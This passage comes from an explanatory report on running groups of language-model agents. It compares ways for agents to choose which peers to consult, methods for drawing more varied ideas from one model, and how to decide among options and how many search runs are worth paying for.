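| How an agent chooses whom to consult | While learning | New questions |
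|---|---|---|
| MACE | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| MACE without the exploration bonus | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| UCB | 29.3 | 22.7 |
| At random | 27.3 | 23.8 |
| Always the same neighbour | 27.0 | 24.7 |
| The model decides, with instructions to explore | 22.6 | 24.3 |

MACE did best, and removing its exploration bonus made it the worst method in both columns. But on new questions, the full version was only 2.2 points better than having each agent consult a fixed neighbour. Using fixed neighbours requires no learning, and it also prevents the whole group from consulting the same peer, because each agent has a different neighbour.

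MACE also has to learn from questions with known answers, because its rewards depend on comparing agents' answers with the correct ones. A larger bonus wasn't always better, because agents then kept consulting peers they already had enough evidence about. Choosing which peers to consult also helped little when the agents were nearly interchangeable. When five copies of one model worked on the same mathematics problems with the same information, MACE scored 50.5 percent on new questions and the fixed-neighbour arrangement scored 49.6 percent.

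### More variety from one model

Copies of a model may start with the same idea, so an operator can try to get more ideas from the model before the agents begin. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of asking a model for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability. Copies that are each asked for a metaphor about time tend to give the most typical one. If the operator instead asks for five metaphors with their probabilities, the model lists alternatives, and the operator could give each agent a different one to develop.

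Zhang and colleagues report that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did, with larger gains for more capable models. They attribute much of the original sameness to training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer familiar text. The method takes little compute, but it can only bring out ideas the model could already produce. The model also estimates the probabilities itself, so a low probability doesn't mean that an idea is original or worth trying.

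Models can also be trained to give more varied answers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated several answers to each request and multiplied each answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differed in meaning from the rest. A useless answer therefore gets almost no reward, however unusual it is. This should make the model less likely to produce repetitive nonsense, as one did when Kong and colleagues trained it for variety.

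On open-ended tasks, the combined reward for quality and diversity led to better and more novel answers than a reward for quality alone. On competition mathematics, it raised both the share of problems the model solved in a single attempt and the share it solved at least once in several attempts. So training for diversity doesn't have to lower quality, but it costs far more than changing the instructions, and companies that rent a model usually can't retrain it this way.

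These results date from 2025, before the current models. When Schaeffer and colleagues told newer models to avoid the obvious metaphor, the effective number of ideas hardly grew, although the researchers didn't ask the models for several answers with probabilities. Neither 2025 paper tested whether a fleet of agents that starts with more varied ideas still has them after a day of working together.

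### Choosing among the options

All these designs leave the group with several options, and it eventually has to choose. Separating the work into stages helps. Agents first develop their ideas without seeing one another's. The operator then tests each result against something outside the group, such as a proof checker, a new experiment or data that no agent has seen. Agents try to combine the best parts only after these tests, and the operator tests each combination against the originals in case it is worse.

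The test used to choose among designs has to be reliable, because the more designs there are, the more likely it is that one scores well by chance. Suppose 100 designs are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The top-scoring design will appear, on average, about 7.5 points better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in automated searches for procedures to solve competition mathematics. The searches picked procedures that had scored well in noisy evaluations but did worse than a simple majority vote on new problems. An operator can reduce the error by retesting the leading candidates on new cases, but this leaves less money for the search.

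Combining ideas can help even when one option is clearly ahead. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that showing the language model two earlier programs gave better results than showing it one, though each additional program helped less.

How much search is worthwhile depends on how often an attempt succeeds. If independent runs each succeed with probability p, the nth run raises the chance of at least one success by

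$$p\,(1-p)^{n-1}$$

For FunSearch's cap set, p was about 0.029, so the first run adds 2.9 percentage points to the chance of at least one success. The 24th adds about 1.5 points, and the 100th adds less than 0.2. An operator who knows the value of a success can stop once the gain is worth less than another run costs. As with repeated attempts at a proof, this works only if the runs don't all fail for the same reason.

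On other problems, one run may be enough. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro*, ran an agent eight times on a famous conjecture in geometry, without access to the web. All eight runs produced a correct or essentially correct disproof. If each run has a 90 percent chance of success, a second run raises the chance of getting at least one disproof by 9 percentage points, and a third raises it by less than 1. An operator who needed only one disproof would have paid for seven more runs with little benefit. The eight proofs were diverse, though, so separate runs of one model don't always follow the same path.

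Operators rarely know p in advance. Gupta and colleagues tested a way to learn during the search. They started several search procedures, stopped the ones with weak early scores and gave the remaining budget to the others. This did better than either committing to one randomly chosen procedure or running a mixture of procedures to the end. For example, an operator can start eight runs, pause them a quarter of the way through and finish the best two, which takes less computation than four complete runs.

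The method worked because early progress strongly predicted the final score on the three problems studied. Protecting slow starters mostly wastes money under those conditions. But if a good idea needs a long time to show any gain, the same rule would discard it, and the group would return to its early leader. An operator can check which case applies by letting a few randomly chosen weak runs continue to the end and counting how often one catches up.
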